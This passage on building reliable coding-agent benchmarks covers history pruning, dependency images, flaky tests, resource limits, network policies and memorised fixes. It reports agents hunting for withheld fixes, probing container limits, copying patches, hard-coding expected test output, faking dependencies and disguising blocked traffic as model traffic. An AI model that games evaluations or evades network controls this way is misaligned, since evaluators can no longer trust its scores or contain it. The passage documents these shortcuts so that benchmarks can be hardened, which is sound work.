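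A properly pruned repository can still contain strong hints. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that for a regression, an older commit to a different file may show the answer. Its normal set-up uses a single commit, but in a variant with the full history, an agent had to fix a regression in bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent recognized the regression from the bug description, searched the history for an issue number, and read the commit it found before editing anything.

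Commits like this are not a leak if they predate the base commit, because the human programmer could read them too. So pruning is the better choice for ordinary development tasks, provided the evaluator checks that it worked. A single-commit repository makes more sense for testing whether a model can devise a repair with no precedent to follow. None of these evaluators reports testing the same model on both a pruned and a single-commit repository, so nobody can say how many points a model loses without the history.

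### Checking that the fix is gone

An evaluator can check most of this before any agent runs. After pruning, every commit left in Git's storage, including unreachable ones, should be the base or one of its ancestors. Maintainers often copy a fix to a release branch, where the same edit has a different hash, so a search for the fix's own hash would miss these copies. Searching the stored files for a distinctive line of the reference patch can catch them. The evaluator can then do a second trial run with the reference patch to see whether the clean-up broke anything.

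The remaining check is to run agents and read their logs. Rajendhran did this after the repair and found no reference to the merged solution or to any commit later than the base. Only two agents had tried to fetch more history. Grok 4.5 in the Cursor scaffold fell from first place to eighth. Pruning alone may not explain the fall, because the company blocked access to GitHub at the same time, and 12 of the 49 contaminated runs had used GitHub's search or other online tools.

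An unchanged score is weaker evidence against a leak than a clean log. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same on SWE-Bench Pro whether the leak was open or closed, so an evaluator who tested only that model could have concluded that there was no leak.

### Searching for a fix that is not there

Removing the fix does not stop agents from looking for it. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three openly available models on SWE-bench Multilingual with the later commits deleted and the network off. A panel of AI judges still found attempted shortcuts in 59 to 91 percent of runs, depending on the model.

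Gui studied the same behaviour on 20 tasks outside the public benchmarks, taken from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Gui chose tasks on which models' scores varied from one attempt to the next, which suggests that the tasks are at the edge of what the models can do. Nine models attempted each task three times. The agents could read the code and propose a solution but could not edit anything. They had no network access, and Gui had pruned the history so that they could not recover any later commit.

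For Gui, cheating begins when an agent reaches for information from after the base commit, or for information that contains the answer itself. There are three levels of severity:

| Severity | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Low | Looks for the fix in later commits or branches, or tries to download it from the project |
| High | Searches Git's raw storage for commits that no reference leads to |
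| Critical | Searches the rest of the disk for newer source code or the withheld tests, or probes the limits of the container |

Gui counts some similar behaviour as honest, including browsing the full history with a routine command, even if later commits happen to appear, and reproducing a fix remembered from training. But Ludwig and colleagues treat writing code from a remembered fix as a shortcut, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable. Both allow agents to read the base commit's ancestors.

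Nearly every model searched for an existing fix at least once, and at least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. In one run on a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in its copy of the repository. It searched the branches, Git's storage, the network and the disk, found nothing, and made its own plan. GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the bug in its task had since been fixed in FFmpeg and tried to download the current code. When that failed, it worked out a solution from the code it had.

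On the last ten tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made an attempt on nine, while Kimi K2.7 Code had one flagged action, on a task about a build failure. Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged action was on the same task. Gui accepts that inspecting installed packages is ordinary engineering in that task, and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because Jain audited the same model at maximum effort, with the leaks open, and found that it had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro.

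Models searched for a fix more often on tasks where scores varied more. Two of the eight models other than Claude searched on a task with a standard deviation of 0.70, and seven did on one with a standard deviation of 1.03. No model searched when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. Gui takes this variation as a measure of difficulty, but a task that every model always fails would have no variation. The finding therefore concerns tasks that models sometimes solve, and it may not hold for the hardest ones.

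Gui acknowledges leaving out the GPT and Qwen models for technical reasons. Apart from Claude, all the models come from Chinese developers. The results list which kinds of search occurred across three runs but not how often, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of cheating. Some of the classifications are also doubtful. For example, Gui rates listing the installed firmware as critical, but this could be a sensible first step in that task, which concerned a wrong filename for a sound chip's firmware. Because the agents could not edit or test code, they may have searched more than they would in a normal run.

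It is also debatable whether all of this is cheating. Gui does not report telling the agents not to search for the existing fix, and a programmer at work would be right to check whether someone had already solved the problem. The attempts show that agents will use a leak if one exists, but not that they knowingly broke a rule.

Gui believes that models learned the habit during training, in environments where the answer was available and copying it earned a reward. The study does not test this, since it does not examine how the models were trained. Adams and colleagues at Poolside, which trains its own coding model, provide some supporting evidence. During one training run, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by about 20 points over a weekend, and they traced the jump to unpruned history in the task images.

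## Installing the dependencies and checking that the environment works

Restoring the base commit gives the agent the right code, but most programs also need *dependencies* to run: packages by other programmers, a suitable version of the programming language, and often operating system libraries. Evaluators usually install all of this before the agent starts and save the result as an *image*, a stored copy of the whole system from which they can start a fresh container for each run. A mistake in the image can make a correct patch fail or make the bug disappear before the agent starts.

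### Why old code stops running

Most projects list the packages they need, but many don't say which versions. Suppose a Python project from 2021 lists a plotting package by name only. Python's installer, pip, picks the newest version by default, so anyone who installed the project in 2021 got a version that worked with its code. An evaluator who installs it in 2026 gets a newer version, which may lack functions the project calls.

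Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) call this "dependency version drift" in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*. They released their benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, in May 2025 and included only issues opened since January 2024, so they had to deal with drift in code little more than a year old.

Compilers and operating systems also change over time, which can break older software. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to run 51 pieces of software released with published papers on a current version of Linux. Five of the ten released between 2011 and 2018 needed repairs to work with modern compilers and libraries, compared with three of the 41 newer ones.

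### Building the image

The evaluator first finds out which dependency versions the project used at the base commit. Some projects list the exact versions in a file. Otherwise, the evaluator looks in the installation guide, the package's settings and the scripts that automatically test every new change. Those scripts are the best source, probably because they have to work without a person supplying missing steps. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) introduces *SetUpAgent*, an automatic installer that built working environments for 44 repositories when it could read everything, 33 with only the automation files and 15 with only the text documents.

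The next step is to *pin* each dependency, or fix its exact version. If the project did not record the versions it used, they can be chosen by the date of the base commit. Zhang and colleagues put a server between pip and the public package index. The server offers only versions released by that date, so pip installs the newest one available at the time. This "time-machine" works for Python packages, but not for compilers or programs that come with the operating system.

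Evaluators also have to decide how many environments to build for each project. Zhang and colleagues build one for every task, because two commits in the same project may need different libraries. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) builds one for each minor version, so tasks from releases 1.2.1 and 1.2.3 share an environment. It bases each environment on the newest base commit in the group, since developers usually keep dependencies compatible within a minor version and often repair the set-up later. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) works out the installation steps once per repository, from its latest task.

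Sharing one image among tasks saves a great deal of work, and a trial run with the reference patch should expose most older tasks that no longer run. But a shared image may contain a package that the project adopted only later, perhaps in the reference patch itself, and an agent that lists the installed packages could use it as a clue to the solution. Separate images don't always avoid this, because the withheld tests may also need a package that the reference patch introduced.

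The evaluator builds the image from a standard one that contains the language, adding system libraries, the pinned packages and the project itself. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues prepared separate starting images for three versions of Java, because old and new projects need different ones. In languages such as C++, the set-up must also include a command to recompile the project after a patch, because otherwise the tests would run the unpatched program.

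The evaluator then runs the project's existing tests on the unchanged code. Zhang and colleagues accept an environment if the tests pass with "zero or tolerable failures". Some tolerance is reasonable, because a project can already have a few broken tests at a given commit. In their automatic system, *RepoLaunch*, one agent installs the software and another runs the tests and sends any failures back for another attempt.

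Finally, the evaluator freezes the environment. Badertdinov and colleagues save the SWE-rebench image and record the exact version of every Python package after the first successful installation, so that they can rebuild the environment later.

A frozen image can still go out of date when the outside servers it depends on change. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 32 of the 642 tasks download dependencies while the tests run. Dan and colleagues also found that one scaffold would not install on images based on Debian 11, because that release's package sources had reached end of life.

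Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, count this kind of drift among the defects that build up in a benchmark after its release. They audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and found various defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs, but the ranking of 19 agents barely changed.

Terminal-Bench now has versioning rules for such repairs. If a repair changes the agent's environment, every agent must be run again. Pinning a previously unpinned dependency is an exception, and earlier results stand. This exception is too generous if the dependency changed before it was pinned, because two agents on the same leaderboard may have worked with different versions of it.

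### By hand or automatically

METR built its eighteen environments by hand. For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues hired professional engineers, who wrote build instructions for each codebase and refined them until the image could run the code and its tests. This is slow work. Zhang and colleagues report that SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks, required more than 200 hours of work on environments for eleven projects, or about 18 hours per project.

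An automatic pipeline uses a language model to work out how to install the dependencies. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues had a model read the relevant files, write up to three installation recipes, and use the error messages to correct them. They began with about 153,400 candidate tasks and ended with 21,336. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues used an agent that runs commands and responds to their output. It attempted 21,692 repositories at a cost of about nine cents each.

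Others have tested automatic set-up directly. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Docker-Eval*, gave ten models 334 issues in nine programming languages. *EnvAgent* (2026) covers 54 repositories of scientific software. The results look very different, largely because each project defines success in its own way:

| Source | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and colleagues, SWE-rebench | A working recipe for at least one task in the repository | 31% of repositories |
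| Badertdinov and colleagues, SWE-rebench V2 | A working set-up from a single attempt | About 20% of repositories |
| *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* | A historically correct environment | 20–30% of repositories |
| Fu and colleagues | A working environment and a new test that detects the bug | 37.7% for the best model |
| *EnvAgent* | An image that builds and runs | 66.7–90.7% of repositories |

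A side experiment for SWE-rebench V2 offers the fairest comparison with manual work. It used 103 tasks that already had a working manual set-up, and counted an automatic set-up as correct only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the manual one. The best agent succeeded on 27.1 percent of tasks with one attempt and 62.7 percent with ten. A fixed sequence of model calls, without an agent that could react, improved only from 12.1 to 15.7 percent. Since every task had a working manual set-up, the remaining failures come from the tool, not the projects.

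The agents chose incompatible language versions, missed system libraries, or stopped once a set-up looked plausible. Fu and colleagues found that 36 percent of all attempts ended with an image that would not build. The design of the system mattered more than the model. RepoLaunch, the tool behind SWE-bench-Live, succeeded in 8.9 percent of cases on average, compared with 30.6 percent for SWE-Builder, in which four specialised agents share the work and repair errors. RepoLaunch marked 22.4 percent of cases as finished, so most of those set-ups did not work.

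Builders can discard every task whose environment fails the checks, so a low yield does not by itself make a benchmark unfair. But the resulting benchmark measures agents mostly on software that is easy to install. In *Multi-Docker-Eval*, agents succeeded on 54.5 percent of tasks in Go, which has a uniform way of installing packages, and on 27.6 percent in PHP. SWE-rebench V2 also leaves out systems that need several services or an external database, because each task has to fit in one container.

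### Should the agent do the installation itself?

METR argues for installing everything in advance so that the agent starts where a maintainer would. This argument depends on the claims that maintainers begin with a working set-up and that building one takes a different skill from changing the code. If both are true, an agent on a bare machine has more to do than the human did, and its score reflects both skills.

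The claim about maintainers is right for METR's tasks, which experienced developers of the two projects had completed. It is less obviously right for first-time contributors, who also have to install the project. But a contributor in 2021 could install the newest packages, which the project worked with at the time. An agent that installs the same commit in 2026 has to deal with five years of package updates that no human faced when writing the change. So the argument for installing the dependencies in advance holds even when the human had to install them too.

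There is also decent evidence that set-up is a separate skill. On SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7 percent of tasks and Kimi K2 resolved 27.7 percent. In the set-up tests by Fu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.5 percent and a version of Kimi K2 scored 37.6 percent. The scaffolds differ between the two studies, and the versions of Kimi K2 may too, but a 15-point lead would be unlikely to vanish if changing code and installing it required the same ability.

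In *DeployBench*, installation is the whole task. The agent gets a research paper, its code and a new virtual machine, and must make one of the paper's experiments run. Wang and colleagues then run a small version of that experiment with a script the agent has not seen. For a paper on fine-tuning language models, the script trains on 64 examples for three steps and checks that the method's own output files appear. Five models passed between 7.8 and 51.0 percent of the tasks.

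Of the 181 failures, 102 occurred because the agent wrongly decided it had finished. Typically, it had run its own check, which was easier than the real experiment or tested something else. An agent that had to install a project before fixing a bug could make the same mistake and then test its patch in an environment that only partly works.

The argument also depends on agents doing noticeably worse without a working environment, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Dockerless* (2026) compares four models on three benchmarks, once with the prepared images and once with a minimal Ubuntu image that has neither the project's dependencies nor its test runner. With the minimal image, scores fell by 7.1 points on average and 13.9 at most. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, lost only 3 to 4 points on each benchmark. Strong models can evidently write many correct patches by reading the code. But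 the loss varies by model, so leaving out the environment would distort comparisons between models as well as lower their scores.

Installing the dependencies before the agent starts is the right choice for measuring how well the agent changes code and for comparing it with a maintainer. But the score will overstate how useful the agent is to someone who gives it an unfamiliar project on an empty machine. An evaluator who cares about that should measure installation separately, because a combined score would not show whether a failure came from the installation or the code change.

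An agent may still have to do this work when it is given a prepared image. In the prompt for the SWE-rebench leaderboard, Badertdinov and colleagues tell agents that they may install missing packages and repair the environment if it prevents them from running tests. Installing packages this way requires a network connection, so an evaluator who blocks the network has to install everything beforehand or, like Jain, allow access to a short list of package servers.

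### Three checks before any agent runs

In a finished environment, the unchanged repository should fail the task, the reference patch should pass it, and repeated runs should give the same result.

If the unchanged repository passes the hidden tests, the agent has nothing to fix. This can happen when the bug was in a dependency and the installed version no longer has it. If the reference patch fails, every correct solution will probably fail too. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, for example, the image lacked a security library called SoftHSM, so the test program skipped a test that needed it. The grader counted the skipped test as a failure.

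All 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 meet the first two conditions. Dan and colleagues report that each task has also been solved by at least one of the leading models, which is further evidence that the environments work. In one respect it is better evidence than the reference patch, which shows only that the grader accepts the human's solution, because an agent has to get through the whole task in the container.

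Tests need to be run repeatedly because some are *flaky*: they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. The result may depend, for instance, on how quickly the machine responds or on the order in which two processes finish. A single flaky test causes little trouble, but a patch must pass every required test, so small failure rates add up.

Suppose a task requires 50 tests to pass and each fails at random 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. A correct patch passes all of them with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the grader rejects correct work about 39 percent of the time. Fifty tests is close to the median for a SWE-bench task, but the assumption of independence is more doubtful. If the tests fail together, say because an overloaded machine makes them all time out, the rejection rate could be as low as 1 percent.

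An evaluator can use the same arithmetic to decide how many trial runs to do. Three runs would miss the problem in this task about 22 percent of the time, because the reference patch would pass all three with a probability of 0.605³. Ten runs would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Repeated runs are less likely to catch milder problems. A task with only one such test would get through three runs 97 percent of the time, but it would reject only one correct patch in a hundred.

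For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues ran each candidate task three times and kept it only if every test gave the same result each time. This removed 970 of 33,049 tasks, or about 3 percent. The remaining 32,079 must still include some tasks whose test results vary less often.

Deng and colleagues also ran the reference solutions for SWE-Bench Pro several times and dropped any task with inconsistent results. Even so, Dan and colleagues later discarded 16 tasks because the list of fail-to-pass tests named a whole file, so one flaky or unrelated test in the file could make a correct patch fail. If the list names individual tests, an evaluator can remove the flaky ones and keep the task, as long as a reliable fail-to-pass test remains.

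### When the installed program already contains the fix

An environment can pass all three checks and still mislead the agent. Jain describes a SWE-bench Multilingual task based on a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line program for extracting data from files. The repository held the old, buggy source code, but the image also had a preinstalled copy of jq, and the image had been built after the maintainers fixed the bug. The agent ran this copy to reproduce the problem, found that it worked correctly, and inferred that the issue had already been solved. It then started looking for the existing fix instead of working one out.

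The agent is partly to blame, because a careful programmer would have compiled jq from the repository before concluding that the bug was gone. But no programmer who picked up the issue in 2019 could have had that copy of jq, and the agent's inference from it was correct. The evaluator had left evidence of the fix in the environment, which gave the agent a reason to look for it.

The three checks would probably miss this, because a project's tests normally run the program compiled from the repository, not any other copy. The date limit of Zhang and colleagues would miss it too, since pip does not install system programs. An evaluator can catch the problem by following the issue's steps inside the finished image, using the command an agent would probably type first. If the bug does not appear, the evaluator should remove the newer copy or replace it with one built from the base commit.

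An image's software can also be too old for a scaffold to install. When Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2, two would not install on some of the older images until the team added newer system packages. The team then used the same modified images for every combination of model and scaffold, so none had an advantage.

Those two scaffolds also came with their own version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, while the grader used a different one. In 13 of the 5,778 runs, an agent rebuilt part of the project with the scaffold's version and the grader then crashed. These runs count as failures even though some of the patches may have been correct. Checking the image alone would not have revealed the conflict, because it arose only once a scaffold was installed. Dan and colleagues also added a missing fact about the environment to five of the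 task statements, such as the exact version of a dependency or the absence of a network.

### Memory, processors and time

Limits on memory, processors and time can change the score even if the right packages are installed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company began measuring this effect after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6 percent of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

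The cause was the way Anthropic's system enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor allowances. Container systems have one setting for the amount each container is guaranteed and another for the limit above which the system stops it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory could end a run. The official leaderboard used a provider that let containers exceed the allowance temporarily.

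Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from this strict one to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent under the strict setting to 2.1 percent with three times the allowance, and to 0.5 percent with no limit. Up to three times the allowance, the score changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that had crashed were not on track to solve the task anyway.

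Between three times the allowance and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. The agent could now use approaches that a smaller machine would not support, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In total, removing the limit raised the success rate by 6 points over the strict setting.

One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some agents start by installing Python's standard data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using what is already installed, and succeed. A failure under the tight limit reflects the agent's choice to install the packages, but that choice is poor only on a small machine. An ordinary laptop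 has enough memory to install them.

The effect is smaller for tasks that start from a human code change. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with different amounts of memory, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Scores for other Claude models on Terminal-Bench changed in the same direction, but the company has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it has not measured this.

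Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both the guaranteed amount and the upper limit for each task. The gap between them should be large enough to absorb brief spikes but small enough that scores at the two levels do not differ by more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the allowance met this condition. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. The top systems on SWE-Bench Pro V2 differ by a few tenths of a point, so by that standard readers cannot rank them using results that different evaluators obtained on different machines.

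Terminal-Bench used this method to reset the time, memory and processor limits for version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely reach. Dan and colleagues allow 50 minutes per task on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and grade whatever patch exists when the time runs out. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs and still passed 65 of them. The other 13 runs make up more than a third of its failures, and some of them might have passed with a longer limit.

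## Answers outside the repository: the public web and the model's memory

Cleaning the repository removes only the local copy of the fix. The original pull request is usually still on the project's public site, later releases contain the same lines, and the model may have read either in training. An agent *retrieves* the fix if it finds it during a run, which is a leak, and a model *recalls* the fix if it writes it from memory. Recall requires *training contamination*, the presence of the task or its solution in the model's training data. An evaluator can prevent retrieval by restricting network access, but that doesn't prevent recall.

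### When looking something up becomes copying

Programmers consult manuals, forums and other people's code, and an agent that does the same isn't cheating. A workable rule is to allow only pages that could have existed if nobody had yet done the task. This rule allows a library's manual but excludes the merged pull request that completed the task.

Adams and colleagues describe a harder case from Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the task *path-tracing-reverse*, their agent searched the web for similar problems and found smallpt, a short published program that renders images by tracing rays of light. The agent took ideas from it, but the program was not a solution to the task. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a central skill in programming. It is not cheating under the test either, since smallpt would be online even if the task did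 not exist. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write such a program unaided should still block such lookups, even honest ones.

In another example from Adams and colleagues, an agent repairing a function in astropy, an astronomy library, tried to download release 4.3 of the library, saying that it wanted to see a much older version. They list this among the attempts to find a solution online. If the release really was older than the base commit, though, it was no more a leak than the base commit's own history. Downloading a later release would have been a leak, so a reviewer has to check the date of what the agent fetched as well as the site it came from.

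Search can also help an agent without giving it the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal a question's origin in a benchmark, pages with the question's source material, and pages that state the answer. For a coding task, these might be a link that mentions SWE-bench, the discussion of the original pull request, and the reference patch. The link contains no code, but the agent can learn from it that a solution exists somewhere. Jain reports that one agent found a copy of SWE-bench online with both the withheld tests and the reference patch. Another obtained the test files and hard-coded the expected error message.

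### Cursor's audit

Jain's figures come from an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw the task statement and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed, so a pass could not influence its judgement. In 57 percent of the runs, the agent had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9 percent, it had taken the fix from later commits in the repository. In 63 percent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix.

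Cursor then ran the benchmark again with a single-commit repository and no network access except to a short list of package servers. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Jain gives more results for SWE-bench Multilingual, including these:

| System | History and network open | History and network closed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
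| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% | −9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (maximum effort) | 84.8% | 80.5% | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 79.0% | 75.2% | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% | −3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% | −0.3 |

The ranking changed too. Among the eighteen combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth.

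A model that copies a fix may still be able to write one itself. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of the 731 tasks with everything open, and it had copied the fix on 63 percent of those, or about 400. With the history and the network closed, it passed about 103 fewer tasks. If it had copied on all 103, it could still solve about three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself. Dan and colleagues found much the same while preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2. An unnamed leading model had copied the reference patch from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them (68 percent) with GitHub blocked.

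An evaluator who finds copying should rerun the tasks without access to the fixes, rather than count every copied solution as a failure. Counting them as failures would have given Opus 4.8 a score of about 32 percent, but it scored 73 percent without access to the fixes.

The drop in score is only a rough measure of copying. Closing the network also blocks documentation, so the agent may have lost some tasks on which it had been using the web legitimately. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for the fix more often when told to keep working without stopping. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large, though. Dan and colleagues cite another team's repair of SWE-Bench Pro, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

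Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because Composer competes with the Claude and GPT models. But the audit was probably not designed to embarrass competitors, since Composer had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro and Jain says that Cursor does not consider Composer's ordinary score on that benchmark reliable. The company's interest is clearer in Jain's preference for benchmarks built from private code, because Cursor has its own, CursorBench.

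Jain also concludes that newer, more sophisticated models do this far more often than older ones. The Claude results fit this conclusion, since Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on each benchmark and every later version in the table lost more. The GPT results show no such trend. The small drop for Opus 4.6 may depend on the set-up, because it lost 6.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro in the separate comparison that removed only the later history.

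Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any of these models, also breaks the pattern. When Dan and colleagues ran it with network access, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5 percent) and downloaded the task's repository in 25 of those. Their prompts and scaffolds differ from Cursor's, so this does not prove that Opus 5 copies less than Opus 4.8. Still, an evaluator cannot predict copying from a model's release date.

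### Closing one route after another

Poolside found a second leak after fixing the first. Its model's score on SWE-Bench Pro had jumped 20 points to roughly 64 percent, enough to lead the public ranking ahead of much larger models. The staff grew suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not risen, and they traced the jump to unpruned Git history. After pruning the history, Adams and colleagues found the agent looking for the project and its fix on GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it tried package registries, web archives and Bitbucket, another site that hosts code. Some attempts failed, and Adams and colleagues do not say how often the agent tried.

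The problem also affects tasks that don't come from pull requests. One Terminal-Bench task asks an agent to extract the moves from a video of the text adventure *Zork*. Adams and colleagues cite a run in which GPT-5.4 instead looked for the list of commands on a speedrunning site, where players post fast completions of games.

Che, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *GameLogicBench*, tested how network access affects agents' results on tasks in the Godot game engine. In their largest tasks, the agent has to rebuild a component of an existing game project, such as the code that moves a character. Most of these projects are public. They ran five combinations of model and scaffold on these tasks, with the network open and with it closed. With the network open, four of the five retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher than with it closed. The size of each difference is uncertain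 because there are only 23 such tasks. In the closed condition, the prompt also told agents that they had no internet access and that connections would fail at once. This is good practice, because an agent may otherwise waste time trying to connect.

### Four ways to set the network

An evaluator can leave the network open, block particular sites, allow only package registries, or allow no connections except to the model itself.

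| Network policy | Where the agent could still find the fix | What honest work loses |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Anywhere on the public web | Nothing |
| Blocked sites | Archives, copies on other sites, package registries | Useful pages on the blocked sites |
| Package registries only | Later releases of the same project | Online documentation and discussion |
| Model connection only | Nowhere online | Online documentation and any package not already installed |

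Blocking sites is the weakest of the three restrictions, because the evaluator has to think of every site that might have a copy. Poolside also found it awkward, because installing the agent and running the grader both required GitHub, and an agent may have good reason to read a dependency's source code there. Blocking GitHub was still effective for the SWE-bench family, whose fixes are easiest to find there.

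An agent that can reach only package registries may still find the fix there. Registries distribute software releases, often including source code, so an agent fixing a bug in a published library can download a later release and read the corrected file. To prevent this, the registry has to exclude the project itself or offer only versions from before the base commit, as the date-limited server for SWE-bench-Live does.

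For V2, Dan and colleagues change the network settings between stages. The container has full access during set-up, can reach only the model while the agent works, and regains full access for grading. This avoids Poolside's difficulty, since installation and grading can use GitHub while the agent cannot. They also turn off web search tools that run on the scaffold provider's servers, because restricting the container would not affect them. In one run, Gemini disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the model, and the system refused it. However, a closed network can lead agents to take a different shortcut. A few that could not download a dependency built a fake one. Their patches passed in their own containers but failed when Dan and colleagues applied them to a clean copy.

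The argument for open access is that developers use the web. Adams and colleagues call searching for context a vital ability, and say that blocking it would make the evaluation less like the work agents do for customers. Some tasks, such as the one that needs the *Zork* video, cannot run without a connection. The counterargument is that the developer who fixed the bug could not find the fix online, because nobody had written it yet. Open access today therefore gives the agent the fix as well as everything that developer had.

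A copy of the web from the date of the base commit would best match what the developer had, but it is hard to build, so most evaluators have to give the agent either more information than the developer had or less. For tasks taken from public code changes, it is better to give less, provided that everything the work requires is already installed. The score then understates what an agent with a browser could do, but the agent cannot pass by downloading the published solution.

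Web use should be tested separately, with tasks whose answers are not online. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that operate websites. An evaluator who hosts the sites can restrict the network, but on the live web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested, and the tasks and answers need dates.

### What the models remember

None of these policies affects what a model learned before the run. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes in V2 are public and older than the models they tested, and that their protocol does not prevent memorization. Part of Opus 5's 99.4 percent score may therefore come from memorized fixes.

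The best-known evidence of recall comes from OpenAI, which tested three models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal details that model had not been given. A judge model rated each response for contamination. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and staff then read the examples OpenAI published.

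All three models reproduced parts of some tasks from memory. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of the Django username task and reproduced the merged patch, including the file path and line numbers. It gave the maintainers' version of the pattern, not the one Grosse had suggested in the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that an astropy patch had deleted. From only part of an issue's title, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that another Django fix had added.

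Contamination can also help a model pass a flawed test by letting it recall a detail the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new option named `edit_only`, which the task statement does not clearly ask for. While working, the model recalled that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1. A capable model without that memory could have done what the issue asked and still failed the tests.

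These probes show that the models had seen some tasks, but OpenAI does not report how many or how much this raised their scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch word for word. OpenAI still withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark in July because of faulty tasks.

### How much recall adds to a score

One way to test whether a model is recalling an answer is to give it too little information to work the answer out. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named a correct file for 76 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On issues from pandas and PyTorch, two popular projects outside the benchmark, no model exceeded 53 percent. The pattern persisted when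 they excluded issues that mentioned a file path.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, found a wider gap with a stricter measure. Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every edited file for 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 12 percent in BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects. But the BeetleBox fixes seem to involve more files, which makes naming all of them harder. When naming one correct file was enough, the figures were 73 and 43 percent, a smaller but still large gap.

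Comparisons like these do not isolate the effect of memory because the older and newer benchmarks contain different tasks, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes. The issues in one benchmark may simply make their files easier to guess.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoided this by keeping the tasks and disguising the code. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The success rates of four models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguise did not lower success rates, although the agents needed more steps. This suggests that the models had been relying on familiarity with the older code, and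 that the disguise itself does not make tasks much harder.

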